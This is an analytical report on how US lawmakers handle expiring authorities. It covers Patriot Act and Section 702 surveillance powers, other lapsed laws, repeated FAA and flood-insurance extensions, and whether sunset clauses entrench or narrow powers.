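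In March 2006 Congress made 14 of the 16 expiring Patriot Act sections permanent, but it kept an end date on these three powers. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) lists the later deadlines as the end of 2009, February 2010, February 2011, May 2011 and June 2015. Congress renewed the powers unchanged in 2010. According to EPIC's *PATRIOT Act Extension*, both judiciary committees had written bills that added oversight, but neither bill got a floor vote. The renewal included the lone wolf power, which the Justice Department had told the Senate a few months earlier it had never used.

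The pattern broke after Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, leaked documents in 2013 showing that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Section 215 to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The Senate's Republican leaders wanted to extend the powers unchanged but lacked the votes, and the powers expired on June 1, 2015. The next day Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, a reform bill that those leaders had resisted. It revived the three powers until December 2019 but ended bulk collection. Phone companies would keep the records, and the NSA would need a court order based on a specific search term, such as a suspect's number.

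The agencies reported no disruption from the 2015 lapse, according to EFF, a digital rights group, but it lasted only one day. The change in how the NSA got phone records was a bigger test, and Congress allowed time for it. The new rules took effect on November 29, 2015, almost six months after the act passed, according to NSA's *Transparency Report* (2016).

In late 2019 Congress extended the powers for three months as part of a short-term funding measure, according to FCW, a trade publication on government technology. On March 11, 2020, the House passed a longer renewal with some new limits, but the Senate did not take it up before the powers expired on March 15. The next day the Senate passed a 77-day extension (Congressional Record, 2020). By then Congress was occupied mainly with the coronavirus. *House Departs Without Vote to Extend Expired F.B.I. Spy Tools* (Savage, 2020) describes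 House members leaving Washington on March 27 after passing a $2 trillion relief bill, without voting on the extension. The Senate passed its own version of the longer renewal in May, but President Trump threatened a veto, and the two chambers never agreed on a text.

### What the phone-records program cost and found

When these FISA powers expired, *Government FISA Authorities Sunset* (2020) noted that the government had for years called them critical to terrorism investigations. Outsiders with security clearances had checked that claim for phone records.

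A review group appointed by President Obama concluded in December 2013 that the bulk program "was not essential to preventing attacks". The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, quoted that finding when it urged Congress to end the later version as well.

The later version did no better. PCLOB, the federal government's privacy and civil liberties board, found that it had cost at least $100 million and produced 15 intelligence reports in about four years. Only two of those reports gave the FBI information it did not already have, and one of the two led the FBI to open an investigation.

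The program also had a technical fault. An order covered the people a suspect had called and everyone those people had called, so one wrong record at the first step could bring in many more at the second. In 2018 the NSA collected more than 434 million call records, some of them duplicates, from 11 targets, according to FCW. That June it announced that it was deleting three years of records because phone companies had sent data it had no right to receive. It stopped using the program in 2019, but that August the director of national intelligence asked Congress to make the authority permanent.

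The phone-records program had already been off for months when the authority expired in March 2020, so investigators lost nothing. Even the House's renewal bill would have abolished the program. Two members of the privacy board wrote that "the game is not worth the candle". They added that a better-designed program might have worked, and warned against assuming that Americans are safe "irrespective of, rather than because of, our security programs".

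### What investigators used afterwards

The board's findings cover only one use of one power. There is less evidence about the rest of Section 215, partly because the lapse was incomplete.

After a lapse, the law reverted to its wording of October 25, 2001, the day before the Patriot Act. For new cases, the FBI could get records only from hotels, vehicle rental firms, storage facilities and transport companies such as airlines. It also needed specific facts suggesting that the person the records were about was a foreign power or its agent. In the setter model's terms, the reversion outcome was well above zero.

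Congress had also written an exception that lets the FBI keep using the broader power if an investigation began before March 15, 2020, or concerns an offense that began before then. A long-running investigation into a terrorist network could qualify for many years.

Before the lapse, the government obtained several dozen business-records orders a year. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI 2026) counted six in 2023, eight in 2024 and three in 2025, all under the exception for old cases. It identified none under the narrower rule for new cases.

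The number of orders is a poor measure of how much the FBI used the power, so a low count does not show that the FBI never needed it. The three orders in 2025 brought in 268,369 phone numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers, up from 5,421 under the six orders in 2023. Other kinds of surveillance order also fell steeply, from 1,184 in 2018 to 430 in 2021, according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law. The lapse did not affect most of those powers, so something else must have been reducing the FBI's use of the surveillance court.

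Investigators also had substitutes that never expired. The FBI can issue a national security letter, a demand for phone, bank or credit records that needs no judge's approval. The Department of Justice (2026) reported 29,203 such requests and three business-records applications for 2025. These figures suggest that most requests for records never depended on Section 215, though they do not prove that national security letters replaced it, because the letters long predate the lapse and cover fewer kinds of records. This should trouble people who wanted the lapse to protect privacy, because a letter involves less oversight than a court order.

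### Five more lapses

Other expiring laws have come closer to ending completely. Four of the five below gave a public body or private companies some power or protection. The fifth, the assault weapons ban, restricted the public, but its supporters issued the same kind of warning.

| Law and year of lapse | Warning | Measured effect | Restored? | What substituted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent counsel law, 1999 | Presidents could shut down investigations of themselves | None measured | No | Special counsels under Justice Department rules |
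| Assault weapons ban, 2004 | More shootings | Disputed in the United States; more killings in parts of Mexico | No | State bans |
| Export-Import Bank lending, 2015 | Lost exports and jobs | Lending collapsed; client companies shrank | After five months, but large loans took almost four years | Private lenders, foreign export agencies |
| Chemical-plant security rules, 2023 | Terrorists could get at dangerous chemicals | Inspections stopped; effect on safety unknown | Not in the first two years | Voluntary programs, other safety rules |
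| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, 2025 | Sharing would almost stop | Little change overall, less sharing with government | Yes, for short terms | Existing relationships, older legal guidance |

**Independent counsels.** After Watergate, Congress had judges appoint outside prosecutors to investigate senior officials. The law lapsed in 1992, when Republicans were angry about the Iran-Contra investigation, and Congress revived it in 1994. By 1999 Democrats were just as angry about Kenneth Starr's investigation of President Clinton. The Justice Department opposed renewal, and so did Starr, although people who hold a delegated power rarely ask a legislature to end it. When the law expired that year, existing investigations could continue, and Justice Department rules for special counsels took effect. Robert Mueller investigated President Trump under those rules from 2017.

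The Justice Department rules that replaced the independent counsel law were weaker, because an attorney general can rewrite them. Their legal basis was also open to attack. In 2024, 25 years after the law lapsed, a federal judge in Florida dismissed criminal charges against Trump, ruling that no statute authorized the appointment of the special counsel who had brought them. Other courts had accepted such appointments. Still, the expired law had explicitly provided for outside prosecutors, so this problem was a result of the lapse.

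The 1994 assault weapons ban covered certain semiautomatic guns and magazines holding more than ten rounds, but people could keep and resell those made before it. Christopher Koper's 2004 evaluation for the Justice Department found that assault weapons were used in only about 2 to 8 percent of gun crimes before the ban. He predicted that the effects of renewing the ban would be "small at best and perhaps too small for reliable measurement". Researchers still disagree about how its expiry affected mass shootings.

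The clearest evidence of harm from the end of the federal assault weapons ban comes from Mexico, which had not been part of the debate in Congress. California kept its own ban when the federal one expired, while Texas, Arizona and New Mexico had none. Dube, Dube and García-Ponce (2013) compared Mexican towns along the border and found that killings rose more near those three states than near California.

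**Export loans.** The Export-Import Bank lends to foreign buyers of American goods and guarantees loans from others. Its authority to make new commitments lapsed at the end of June 2015. Supporters forced a vote in the House and won 313 to 118, and Congress restored the authority that December. But the bank could not approve deals above $10 million until May 2019, when the Senate confirmed enough directors. New commitments fell from about $20 billion in fiscal year 2014 to about $3.4 billion in 2017.

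Private lenders took over much of the financing for Boeing's aircraft, which seemed to support critics who called the bank a subsidy for large companies. But Matray, Müller, Xu and Kabir (2024) later found that companies that had relied on the bank lost sales and cut investment and jobs compared with similar companies. Of the five warnings, this one has the best evidence. The lapse also shows that restoring an authority does not necessarily restore the function it supported.

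Federal rules required about 3,200 high-risk chemical sites to have security plans and submit to inspections. The House voted 409 to 1 to extend the rules in July 2023, but Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican who wanted a vote on a bill about duplicated federal programs, blocked a quick vote in the Senate. When the rules lapsed, inspectors lost the right to enter the sites, and the government stopped checking workers' names against its terrorist watch list. It had been checking about 9,000 names a month. More than a third of past inspections had found at least one security gap.

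**Cyber threats.** The law that shields companies when they share information about cyber threats lapsed from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and again from January 31 to February 3, 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Just before the first lapse, a former Pentagon adviser, quoted in Baker McKenzie's *CISA liability protections terminate* (2025), predicted that sharing would "almost cease to exist overnight".

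About a month after the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) lapsed, Nick Andersen, a senior official at the federal cybersecurity agency, said that sharing was "holding steady", according to The Record's *Cyber info sharing 'holding steady' despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says* (2025). Andersen wanted a ten-year renewal and so had reason to report damage, which makes his account more credible. Errol Weiss, of a group through which health organizations share threat information, saw almost no effect among its members. But he told Infosecurity Magazine, in *CISA 2015 Receives Extension, Offering Brief Relief for Cyber Information Sharing* (2025), that organizations had become less willing to share with the federal government. He also saw federal agencies sharing less in return, but they had been losing staff, so the lapse was only one possible cause.

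Companies could still legally share cybersecurity information after the law lapsed. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, told clients that information they had shared before the lapse stayed protected and that they could look to government policy from before 2015 for guidance. Senators soon proposed a bill to retroactively protect sharing during the gap, so companies could hope their risk would disappear. The government's automated system mostly sends out warnings that agencies supply, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that officials were already building it under other powers before the law passed.

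The cyber threat-sharing law is now due to expire on December 11, 2026. Industry groups want Congress to extend it through 2035 in the annual defense bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Senator Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked any long renewal that does not also stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. A House spending bill introduced on December 8 would give the law another short extension (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*).

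### Why the record makes lapses look safe

Legislatures choose which authorities to let lapse, and they mostly choose ones they can do without. These cases therefore don't prove that officials exaggerate the danger of a lapse.

Suppose 100 authorities come up for renewal, officials warn that letting each one lapse would cause serious harm, and half of the warnings are true. Congress lets 11 authorities lapse, one for which the warning was true and ten for which it was false. A researcher who studied those 11 lapses would find serious harm in one case and might conclude that about 91 percent of warnings are false, when the real figure is 50 percent.

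The lapses of the Patriot Act provisions and the independent counsel law are not much of a guide to what would happen if a legislature cut off an authority that people were using every day. By the time the Patriot Act provisions lapsed in 2020, the NSA had already shut down the most controversial program, and an exception for old cases protected much of the rest. When the independent counsel law lapsed, the Justice Department had a replacement ready, and almost nobody with influence wanted the original back.

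A lapse is better evidence when its cause had little to do with how much anyone needed the authority. The lapses of the chemical and cybersecurity laws come closest to this standard, because large majorities wanted both laws and Senator Paul held them up over other issues. Need may still have played a part, since Senate leaders could have overcome his objections by giving up several days of floor time, and they might have done so if they had expected a disaster within the week.

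The legislature also partly chooses how long a lapse lasts. It will probably act quickly if damage appears quickly, so the long lapses available for study tend to be the ones that did the least harm at first. Some lapses do cause harm within days, as those in federal flood insurance and aviation programs did.

These cases include only authorities that were allowed to lapse, so they are weaker evidence about warnings in general than about each individual warning. The prediction that cyber sharing would almost cease overnight was wrong, but that is not a reason for a legislator to dismiss a similar prediction about a power that has never lapsed. It would be more useful to ask whether the activity would stay legal without the law, whether the parties have established relationships, and whether there is a fair chance of retroactive protection, because those conditions kept cyber sharing going.

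### Harm that is slow or that nobody measures

When no harm is reported after an authority lapses, there may have been no harm, the harm may not have arrived yet, or nobody may be in a position to see it. The evidence supports the first explanation for the NSA's phone-records program. Officials with access to the secret files had looked for benefits and found very few, and the program had stopped before its authority lapsed.

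A lapse is likely to cause harm slowly when the authority's effects take years to fade. The Export-Import Bank's existing loans stayed in force after June 2015, so the buyers they financed noticed nothing at first. Information-sharing relationships also weaken slowly. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share cyber threat information, said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he had not seen "too much change", but he thought the law's uncertain status might have discouraged organizations from starting to share or from sharing more. A survey of the alliance's current members would miss the companies that stayed away. Daniel's concern is still a guess, but a six-week lapse was too short to reveal that kind of harm.

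The chemical rules are the hardest case to judge, because the lapse also stopped the inspections that would have revealed any decline in security. Plant owners may or may not have kept their guards and fences. The absence of an attack is weak evidence either way. If the rules had been preventing an average of one attack every 20 years, the chance of seeing none in the first three years without them would still be about 86 percent.

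Security gaps would be far more common than attacks, so they would give an earlier warning. Inspectors could look for them by comparing a sample of sites with their last inspection reports, but they would now need each owner's permission, and the owners who had cut security most would have the least reason to give it.

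## Deciding whether to grant a short extension

A legislature that has not agreed on new terms by the deadline can let the authority lapse, renew it for years on the existing terms, or extend it for a few weeks or months and keep negotiating. A short extension usually looks safest, because the authority continues and nobody has to concede anything. Congress has used short extensions dozens of times for aviation and flood insurance, two programs that few members wanted to end.

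### Aviation: 23 extensions and a partial shutdown

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs US air traffic control and gives airports construction grants. Taxes on tickets and fuel pay for much of this. The law that authorized those taxes and grants expired at the end of September 2007, and the House and Senate did not agree on a long-term replacement until February 2012. In between, Congress passed 23 extensions, which lasted from five days to six months (Eno Center for Transportation, 2018).

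The first 20 short extensions of the FAA's authority passed "without controversy", according to the Department of Transportation (2011). In July 2011 the House added a provision to the next one changing the rules on which small communities could have subsidized flights. Objections to that change stalled the extension in the Senate (Elias, 2011, *Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) Reauthorization*). Senators were also fighting a provision in the House's long-term bill that would have made it harder for some airline workers to unionize. The authority lapsed at the end of July 22.

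Planes kept flying, but the FAA sent almost 4,000 employees home without pay and halted construction projects. Williams, in *Congressional Waste*, reports that 70,000 construction workers were also laid off. The ticket taxes lapsed too, and CBS News' *ConsumerWatch* (2011) reported that most airlines raised their fares and kept the difference.

The FAA estimated that the government lost about $200 million a week in taxes, or roughly $400 million over two weeks, according to GAO's *Airport and Airway Trust Fund* (2012). Williams puts the loss at $350 million. Congress later reinstated the taxes retroactively, but the tax authorities excused airlines and passengers from paying them for those two weeks. Even the higher estimate was less than 4 percent of what the aviation fund had taken in the year before, and the fund's uncommitted balance still grew in 2011.

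The lapse ended on August 5, when the Senate passed the House bill without amendment in a 26-second vote, leaving the subsidy change in place. The dispute over unions continued through another extension, until Senate and House leaders settled it on January 20, 2012 (ENR's *Deal on Labor Provision Removes Barrier for FAA Bill*). Congress then passed a 23rd extension, to February 17, and the long-term law took effect three days before it expired.

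That law ran until September 2015, and Congress extended it at least five times over the next three years. By December 2023 Congress was extending a later aviation law in the same way, according to ENR's *Congress passes new FAA stopgap keeping funds flowing*.

### Flood insurance: 36 extensions and no agreement

The National Flood Insurance Program is the main source of flood insurance for American homes, with about 4.5 million policies. Banks generally cannot give a mortgage on a property in a high-risk flood area unless it is insured against floods. If the program's authority lapses, it cannot sell or renew policies, so some buyers cannot complete a purchase. Existing policies stay in force until they expire, and the government keeps paying claims as long as it has the money.

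The program's last long-term authorization ended in September 2017. The Congressional Research Service (2026) counted 35 short extensions between then and March 2026, and Congress passed another in September. The extensions have lasted about three months on average.

Congress missed five of those 36 deadlines. The program lapsed for three days in January 2018, eight hours that February and about 13 hours in March 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *What Happens If the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP) Lapses?* (2025). It lapsed again for 43 days during the government shutdown of October and November 2025, and for a few days from the end of January 2026. The 2026 lapse was mainly due to a fight over money for the Department of Homeland Security, which held up the government funding package containing the program's extension (Insurance Journal's *Opportunity for Private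 Flood Insurers With Threat of Another NFIP Lapse* (2026)).

Estimates suggest that more than 1,400 home sales a day fell through or were delayed when the National Flood Insurance Program lapsed for a month in June 2010. The current figure is about 1,300 a day, but people use it to mean two different things. The National Association of Home Builders, in *House Closings Could Be Delayed This Weekend if NFIP Lapses* (2026), gives it as the number of daily sales of properties that rely on the program. Simpson (2026), in *National Flood Insurance Program Could Lapse (Again) This Week*, cites the National Association of Realtors as saying that a lapse can disrupt that many sales.

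At 1,300 sales a day, 43 days comes to about 56,000 sales. That figure is best treated as an upper limit, because some buyers can use private insurance and some lenders suspended the insurance requirement during the 2025 lapse. The Congressional Research Service found only early reports that the lapse may have hurt housing markets in states such as Florida. Builders and realtors want a long renewal, so they have a reason to favor the higher estimate.

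The program's authority now expires at 11:59 pm on Friday, December 11, 2026. A House bill would renew it for five years, limit annual premium increases and increase spending on reducing flood damage, but members have not agreed on the details.

### What repeated extensions cost

An airport typically needs money to design a project before it can seek bids and build. If a grant arrives a few months late, a northern airport can miss the construction season. Bradbury, who ran the airport in Portland, Maine, told a House committee that repeated FAA extensions were particularly hard on northern airports. In AviationPros' *Impact of Delays*, an airport manager explains that a missed design grant delays construction by a year, during which the airport pays to maintain pavement it had planned to replace.

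An extension may also omit some of the powers an expired law granted. In February 2008, the FAA was operating under its fifth extension, and Congress had approved more than $3.5 billion for airport grants. General Aviation News' *Congressional impasse on FAA funding holds AIP grants hostage* (2008) reported that the FAA could not release the money because Congress had not renewed the agency's authority to commit it. An airport association warned that smaller airports might default on their bonds.

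Nobody has a good estimate of how much harm the FAA's short extensions did in total. The FAA told Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), that the extensions had harmed its work, but it listed them together with the 2011 lapse, a government shutdown and automatic spending cuts. The clearest number in GAO's *Aviation Finance* (2015) is 7,099 delayed flights in one week of April 2013, and the spending cuts caused those delays.

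Private companies sell and manage most federal flood policies, and they have to prepare for each deadline too. The largest of them left the program in 2011, reportedly because of the administrative work that lapses and very short renewals created.

Extensions also take up legislators' time, though perhaps less than critics suppose. Congress passed six FAA extensions in 2010 alone. Each needed the approval of both chambers, but most probably took little debate. Flood insurance extensions take even less time, because Congress usually puts them in must-pass spending bills. This makes it easy to extend the program again, but it also exposes flood insurance to every budget fight. A House committee approved a stand-alone extension in January 2026 (GovInfo, *NFIP Extension Act of 2026*, 2026), but Congress kept using spending bills.

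After enough extensions, people plan on the next one. In February 2026, days after Congress had renewed the flood program until September 30, ProgramBusiness' *NFIP Authority Set to Expire September 30, 2026* (2026) told insurance agents to expect another extension in the September funding bill, which is what happened. When everyone expects an extension on the existing terms, those terms become the reversion outcome in practice, and anyone who likes them has little reason to bargain.

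The expectation of another extension can also be wrong. After twenty easy FAA extensions, airports and builders had little reason to prepare for the lapse that came in July 2011. Each short extension also adds a deadline, and with it another chance of an accidental lapse. Congress missed about one in seven of the flood program's deadlines.

### The case for keeping the terms open

A long renewal on the existing terms would avoid most of these problems, but it would also give up the next deadline, which may be critics' best chance to change the program. A short extension preserves that chance without harming home buyers or airport workers, who did not cause the dispute.

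Extra time can also help negotiators. *21…and counting?* (Spence, 2011) reports that the House and Senate had started with more than 200 differences over the FAA and had narrowed them to 12. Few people would have wanted Congress to settle all 200 in a week, or to keep the 2003 terms for another four years. The 45-day extension of Section 702 in April 2026 also produced a promise to publish a secret court ruling, although the government missed the expected date.

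Expecting an extension on existing terms can also protect a legislature from a delegate that wants more power. In the setter model, a proposer gains by making voters afraid to reject its proposal. If members can easily pass an unchanged extension, they can refuse to enlarge the delegate's authority without causing a lapse.

But Congress can still change a program after a long renewal. It renewed the flood program for five years in 2012 and amended its terms in 2014. Repeated extensions don't guarantee changes either. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Congress Again Defers on Reforming Flood Insurance Program* (2019) called the December 2018 renewal the tenth "no-change extension" in a row and said Congress had missed many chances to reduce the cost of flood damage. The program owed about $20 billion then and $22.5 billion by March 2026, and none of the extensions had raised its borrowing limit. In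 effect, Congress has extended the program for more than nine years on largely unchanged terms, with 36 deadlines in that time.

The choice depends mainly on how likely an agreement is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the alternative to short extensions is a five-year renewal on the existing terms, that better terms would be worth 10 units a year, and that each three-month extension does 1 unit of harm by disrupting plans. If the parties have a 25 percent chance of agreeing during each extension, they will need about four extensions, and extending does about 36 units better than the long renewal on average. If the chance is only 2.5 percent, extending does about 6 units worse, because the parties spend most of the five years with disrupted plans and no better terms.

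The number of past extensions cannot show whether another is worth granting. By January 2012, Congress had extended the FAA's authority 22 times, but party leaders had just removed the biggest obstacle to a long-term renewal, so one more extension was likely to be worthwhile.

### Four tests for the next extension

A legislator can ask four things before voting for an extension:

- **What is the time for?** Someone should be able to name the work that remains and choose a date that fits it.
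- **What is blocking agreement?** The answer should be a specific dispute, and it should have moved since the last extension.
- **How many more will there be?** The law should set a limit before the first extension, while nobody yet depends on having another.
- **What changes each time?** Each further extension should alter the terms a little, so that nobody can keep the existing ones simply by waiting.

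| Test | FAA, January 2012 | Flood insurance, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Finish a few remaining issues and give notice of the final bill | Keep federal programs funded until December |
| Obstacle | Union rules, settled days earlier | No single dispute named |
| Limit on number | None | None |
| Change in terms | None | None |

The January 2012 extension did well on the first two tests. John Mica, who chaired the House transportation committee, told AIN, an aviation news service, what the extra time was for. He chose a shorter period than members had first discussed because he thought they could resolve the remaining issues quickly (AGC's *House extends FAA authorization* (2012)). Blake Farenthold, a Texas Republican who disliked putting things off, supported the extension because "we actually see the end of the road", according to the Alliance for Aviation Across America (2012).

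Identifying an obstacle does not justify an extension unless someone is working on it. In the same debate, Representative Jerry Costello, a Democrat, complained that House leaders had still not appointed negotiators for a bill the House had passed almost a year earlier (Costello 2012, in *Airport and Airway Extension Act of 2012*). The House had therefore not used the time from earlier extensions for formal negotiations.

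Neither extension met the last two tests, so there is less evidence that those tests would work. Congress can always vote to exceed a limit it has set, but members would have to break their own rule openly, which is harder than adding a line to a spending bill.

Changing the terms in an extension is riskier. In July 2011 one chamber wrote a change into an extension at the deadline, which led to a shutdown. Scheduling the changes in the original law would be safer. For example, the first extension could continue everything, the second could bar the delegate from starting new kinds of work, and the third could require it to hand some existing work to others. The changes should be unwelcome to supporters of the existing terms but mild enough that the legislature would let them happen. Even then they may not produce a deal, since the automatic spending cuts that Congress adopted in 2011 were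 meant to force one and failed.

These tests would also suit the 90-day orders that keep some US power plants open. By these tests, Congress should extend flood insurance once more on December 11, because a lapse would hurt buyers and probably wouldn't help Congress reach agreement. But the extension should do more than set another date. The House's five-year bill will die when this Congress ends in January, and a federal review council published its own recommendations in May, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council Recommendations for the National Flood Insurance Program*. Congress could choose an expiry date that gives the next Congress time to vote on both, and specify in the extension what will change if the next Congress doesn't vote.

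## Keeping a renewal from enlarging the authority

An extension that changes only the expiry date leaves the delegate with the powers it already had. A full renewal reopens the whole law, and whoever drafts it can add powers that might never have passed on their own.

### How a deadline helps the drafter

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a member thinks renewing a surveillance law is worth 50 points more than letting it lapse, and that a proposed new power would do 20 points of harm. In separate votes, the member would support the renewal and oppose the new power. If one bill contains both, the member votes yes because the package is worth 30 points. If leaders then attach that bill to a defense bill the member values at 500 points, the member would vote no only if the new power did more than 550 points of harm.

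Leaders can put members in this position by releasing the text too late for anyone to work out what the new wording covers. They can also limit amendments. In the House of Representatives, a committee that the majority's leaders control decides which amendments reach the floor. The Senate is more open, but any change it makes sends the bill back to the House, so even a good amendment may cause a lapse if it passes a few hours before the deadline.

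A renewal is even harder to refuse when it is attached to a bill that Congress must pass. But critics of a power can use the same pressure to restrict it, because a president who would veto a new restriction in a separate bill may sign it if the alternative is losing the authority.

### What the 2018 and 2024 renewals changed

Congress renewed Section 702 in 2012 without major changes. The 2018 renewal came after Edward Snowden's leaks and reports that the NSA had broken the program's rules. In April 2017 the NSA had stopped collecting messages that mentioned a foreign target's address but were neither to nor from the target. The 2018 law let the agency resume this collection if the surveillance court approved and Congress was notified. The law also required written rules for searching the data. In some ordinary criminal investigations, it required FBI agents to get a court order before reading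 the results of searches about Americans, but the FBI had obtained no such orders by 2023.

The 2024 law went further in both directions. Its supporters counted 56 reforms, and *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation* (Lauenroth, 2025) lists several of them. FBI agents now needed a written reason and the approval of a supervisor or lawyer before searching for an American's messages, and political appointees could not take part in approving searches. Auditors had to check the searches afterwards. The law also ended nearly all searches that had no national security purpose, and it took away the NSA's option to restart the collection it had stopped in 2017. The total of 56 is not very informative, because a training requirement counts as much as a ban and because some of the reforms put existing FBI rules into law.

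The same law widened the definition of companies that the government can compel to help. The old definition covered phone companies, email services and other communication providers with access to people's messages. The surveillance court and its appeals court had ruled that one company fell outside it. The new definition covers any service provider with access to equipment that is or may be used to carry or store communications. It exempts homes, hotels, restaurants and community facilities, but read literally, it could still include an office landlord with tenants' routers in the basement. The Justice Department promised to use it only for the type of company in the court case, but the law's text contains no such limit.

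Mike Turner and Jim Himes, the leaders of the House Intelligence Committee, added the definition through a floor amendment on April 12, 2024. The House passed the bill the same day, a week before the law was due to expire. An attempt to remove the definition in the Senate failed on the last evening before the deadline. Mark Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, conceded that the wording could have been better and promised to fix it in a later bill. With a few more weeks, the Senate could have fixed the wording before passing the bill.

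The House amendment to require a warrant failed on a 212–212 tie, because an amendment needs a majority to pass. If warrantless searches had needed a majority to continue, the same tie would have ended them.

| Renewal | Powers widened | Powers narrowed |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | No major change | No major change |
| 2018 | NSA could restart collecting messages that mention a target | Written search rules; court orders in some criminal cases |
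| 2024 | More companies covered; drug trafficking added as a purpose; data available for vetting foreign travelers | Approval and written reasons for FBI searches; NSA's restart option removed |

The deadline also helped critics get a shorter renewal in 2024. After a group of House Republicans blocked an earlier version of the bill, its supporters cut the new term from five years to two, so the law came up for renewal again in 2026.

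### The attempt to use the 2026 defense bill

After Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, its supporters wanted to restore it before the existing court approvals run out on March 17, 2027. In November Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, said the plan was to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill. Lauenroth notes that the December 2023 extension was also part of that year's defense bill, as one section of it.

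The officials who run the program argued that delay put lives at risk. Himes, who is likely to chair the House Intelligence Committee in the new Congress, gave a more political reason. Baratta quotes him as saying Congress should act before the newly elected members arrive because "it's going to be a very different 702" early next year. Warner also wanted to renew the law before then.

Opponents objected to both the method and the timing. On November 12, EFF and more than 25 other groups wrote that adding the renewal during final negotiations, without adequate debate and a vote, would be "a serious procedural and substantive failure", according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. In those negotiations, the two chambers settle on a single text that members can normally only accept or reject. The groups wanted a warrant requirement and a ban on the government buying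 personal data it would otherwise need a court order to get. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew* (2026) describes their appeal to keep the renewal out of every must-pass bill. Guariglia (2026) makes the same objection to using a stopgap spending bill in *Mass Surveillance Is Too Important to Shove into Must-Pass Bill*. Senator Ron Wyden told Sledge he had never felt so close to real reform.

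Each side preferred the Congress that would give it better terms. Himes's reason is harder to defend in public because it treats newly elected members' views as a problem to avoid. But waiting is risky too. The new Congress meets on January 3 and will have 73 days to agree on a text that President Trump will sign. If it fails, collection under the existing approvals will stop.

Congress had not restored the Section 702 authority when Representative Mike Rogers introduced the defense bill on December 8. The House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has nine divisions, which cover the State Department, water projects and forests as well as defense. None is devoted to Section 702, though a renewal could fit in the intelligence division or in the last one, "Other Matters".

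### Whether expiry entrenches powers or improves them

*The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions* (Berman, 2013) makes the strongest case against relying on a sunset. She argues that an expiry date makes a harsh law easier to pass because it reassures legislators who worry about civil liberties. The date then fails to correct the law, because supporters of sunsets wrongly expected legislators to decide on renewal at a calmer time and underestimated how far presidents dominate counterterrorism policy. On this view, legislators who insist on a sunset help entrench the mistakes they meant to prevent.

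An Australian case fits her argument closely. In 2003 Parliament let the domestic intelligence agency, ASIO, seek warrants to compel people to answer questions and to detain them for up to seven days. Blackbourn and McGarrity (2016), in *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security*, report that the opposition gave its support in return for a three-year sunset. When the term ended, a parliamentary committee recommended another five years, but Parliament chose ten. In 2014, before the planned review had taken place, Parliament added three more years, citing the growing terrorist threat in Iraq and Syria.

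An independent reviewer had found no situation that required the detention power, and ASIO had never asked to use it. Six of the reviewer's nine recommendations about questioning would have restrained the agency, and Parliament adopted one of them. It adopted two of the other three, including one that removed the rule that questioning must be a last resort. In 2020 Parliament repealed the detention power, but it extended compulsory questioning to espionage and foreign interference and lowered its minimum age from 16 to 14.

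Lauenroth disputes the first half of Berman's argument. He writes that legislatures overreact to attacks whether or not their laws include an expiry date, and cites the permanent authorizations for military force that Congress passed in 2001 and 2002. These examples show that legislatures can overreach without a sunset, but a sunset could still help a harsh bill pass, as one apparently did in Australia. Sunsets did not raise support overall in Underhill and Ayres's experiment, so the effect may depend on a few reluctant legislators whose votes decide the outcome.

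His own case for sunsets starts from the presidential veto. To take back a permanent power from an unwilling president, Congress needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers. If the power is expiring, either chamber can end it by refusing to renew it. In 2021 the House voted 268 to 161 to repeal the 2002 authorization for war in Iraq, but the Senate never voted and the authorization stayed in force. Had it been about to expire, the same House majority could have ended it, though some of those members might have voted differently if their votes alone had settled the matter. Congress repealed the authorization in December 2025 as part of the annual defense bill.

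Lauenroth applies this reasoning to Section 702. The House passed the 2018 renewal by 256 to 164 and the 2024 renewal by 273 to 147, and the Senate votes were 65 to 34 and 60 to 34. None reached the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so he suggests that the privacy limits might not have survived one as separate bills. The votes are weak evidence for this because they were on whole packages. Many members who voted no wanted stronger limits and would probably have supported the weaker ones on their own. President Biden also might not have vetoed rules that the FBI had already largely adopted.

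Lauenroth has better evidence on public debate. Before the 2024 renewal, the government released what he calls unprecedented numbers of court opinions, internal rules and its own assessments of FBI searches. Lawfare, a national security law site, published five articles with "Section 702" in the title in 2018 and 27 in 2023, though this is a crude measure of specialists' interest. Lauenroth concedes that leaks and investigations usually start these debates, but the deadline makes officials respond to them. Lawfare's *The Virtue of Sunsets?* adds that without an expiry date, the argument over bulk phone records might have continued well past 2015, and the program might have been left intact.

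In 2026 the deadline led to much less openness. The government had promised to publish a court ruling in return for a short extension, but did not do so. The president's role also differed from Berman's account, because members of Congress who had been ready to renew withdrew their support over Trump's choice of intelligence director.

The Patriot Act offers a rough comparison between powers with and without an end date. The business-records power kept its end date when 14 other sections became permanent, and Congress later narrowed it and then let it lapse. This supports Lauenroth's view, although the powers that kept end dates were already the most contested. Each of the two later renewals of Section 702 added both limits and powers. Berman's claim that sunsets fail to prompt serious reconsideration is too strong given that record, but the record also gives little support to the expectation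 that an expiry date will shrink an authority.

### How much of the fall in FBI searches renewal caused

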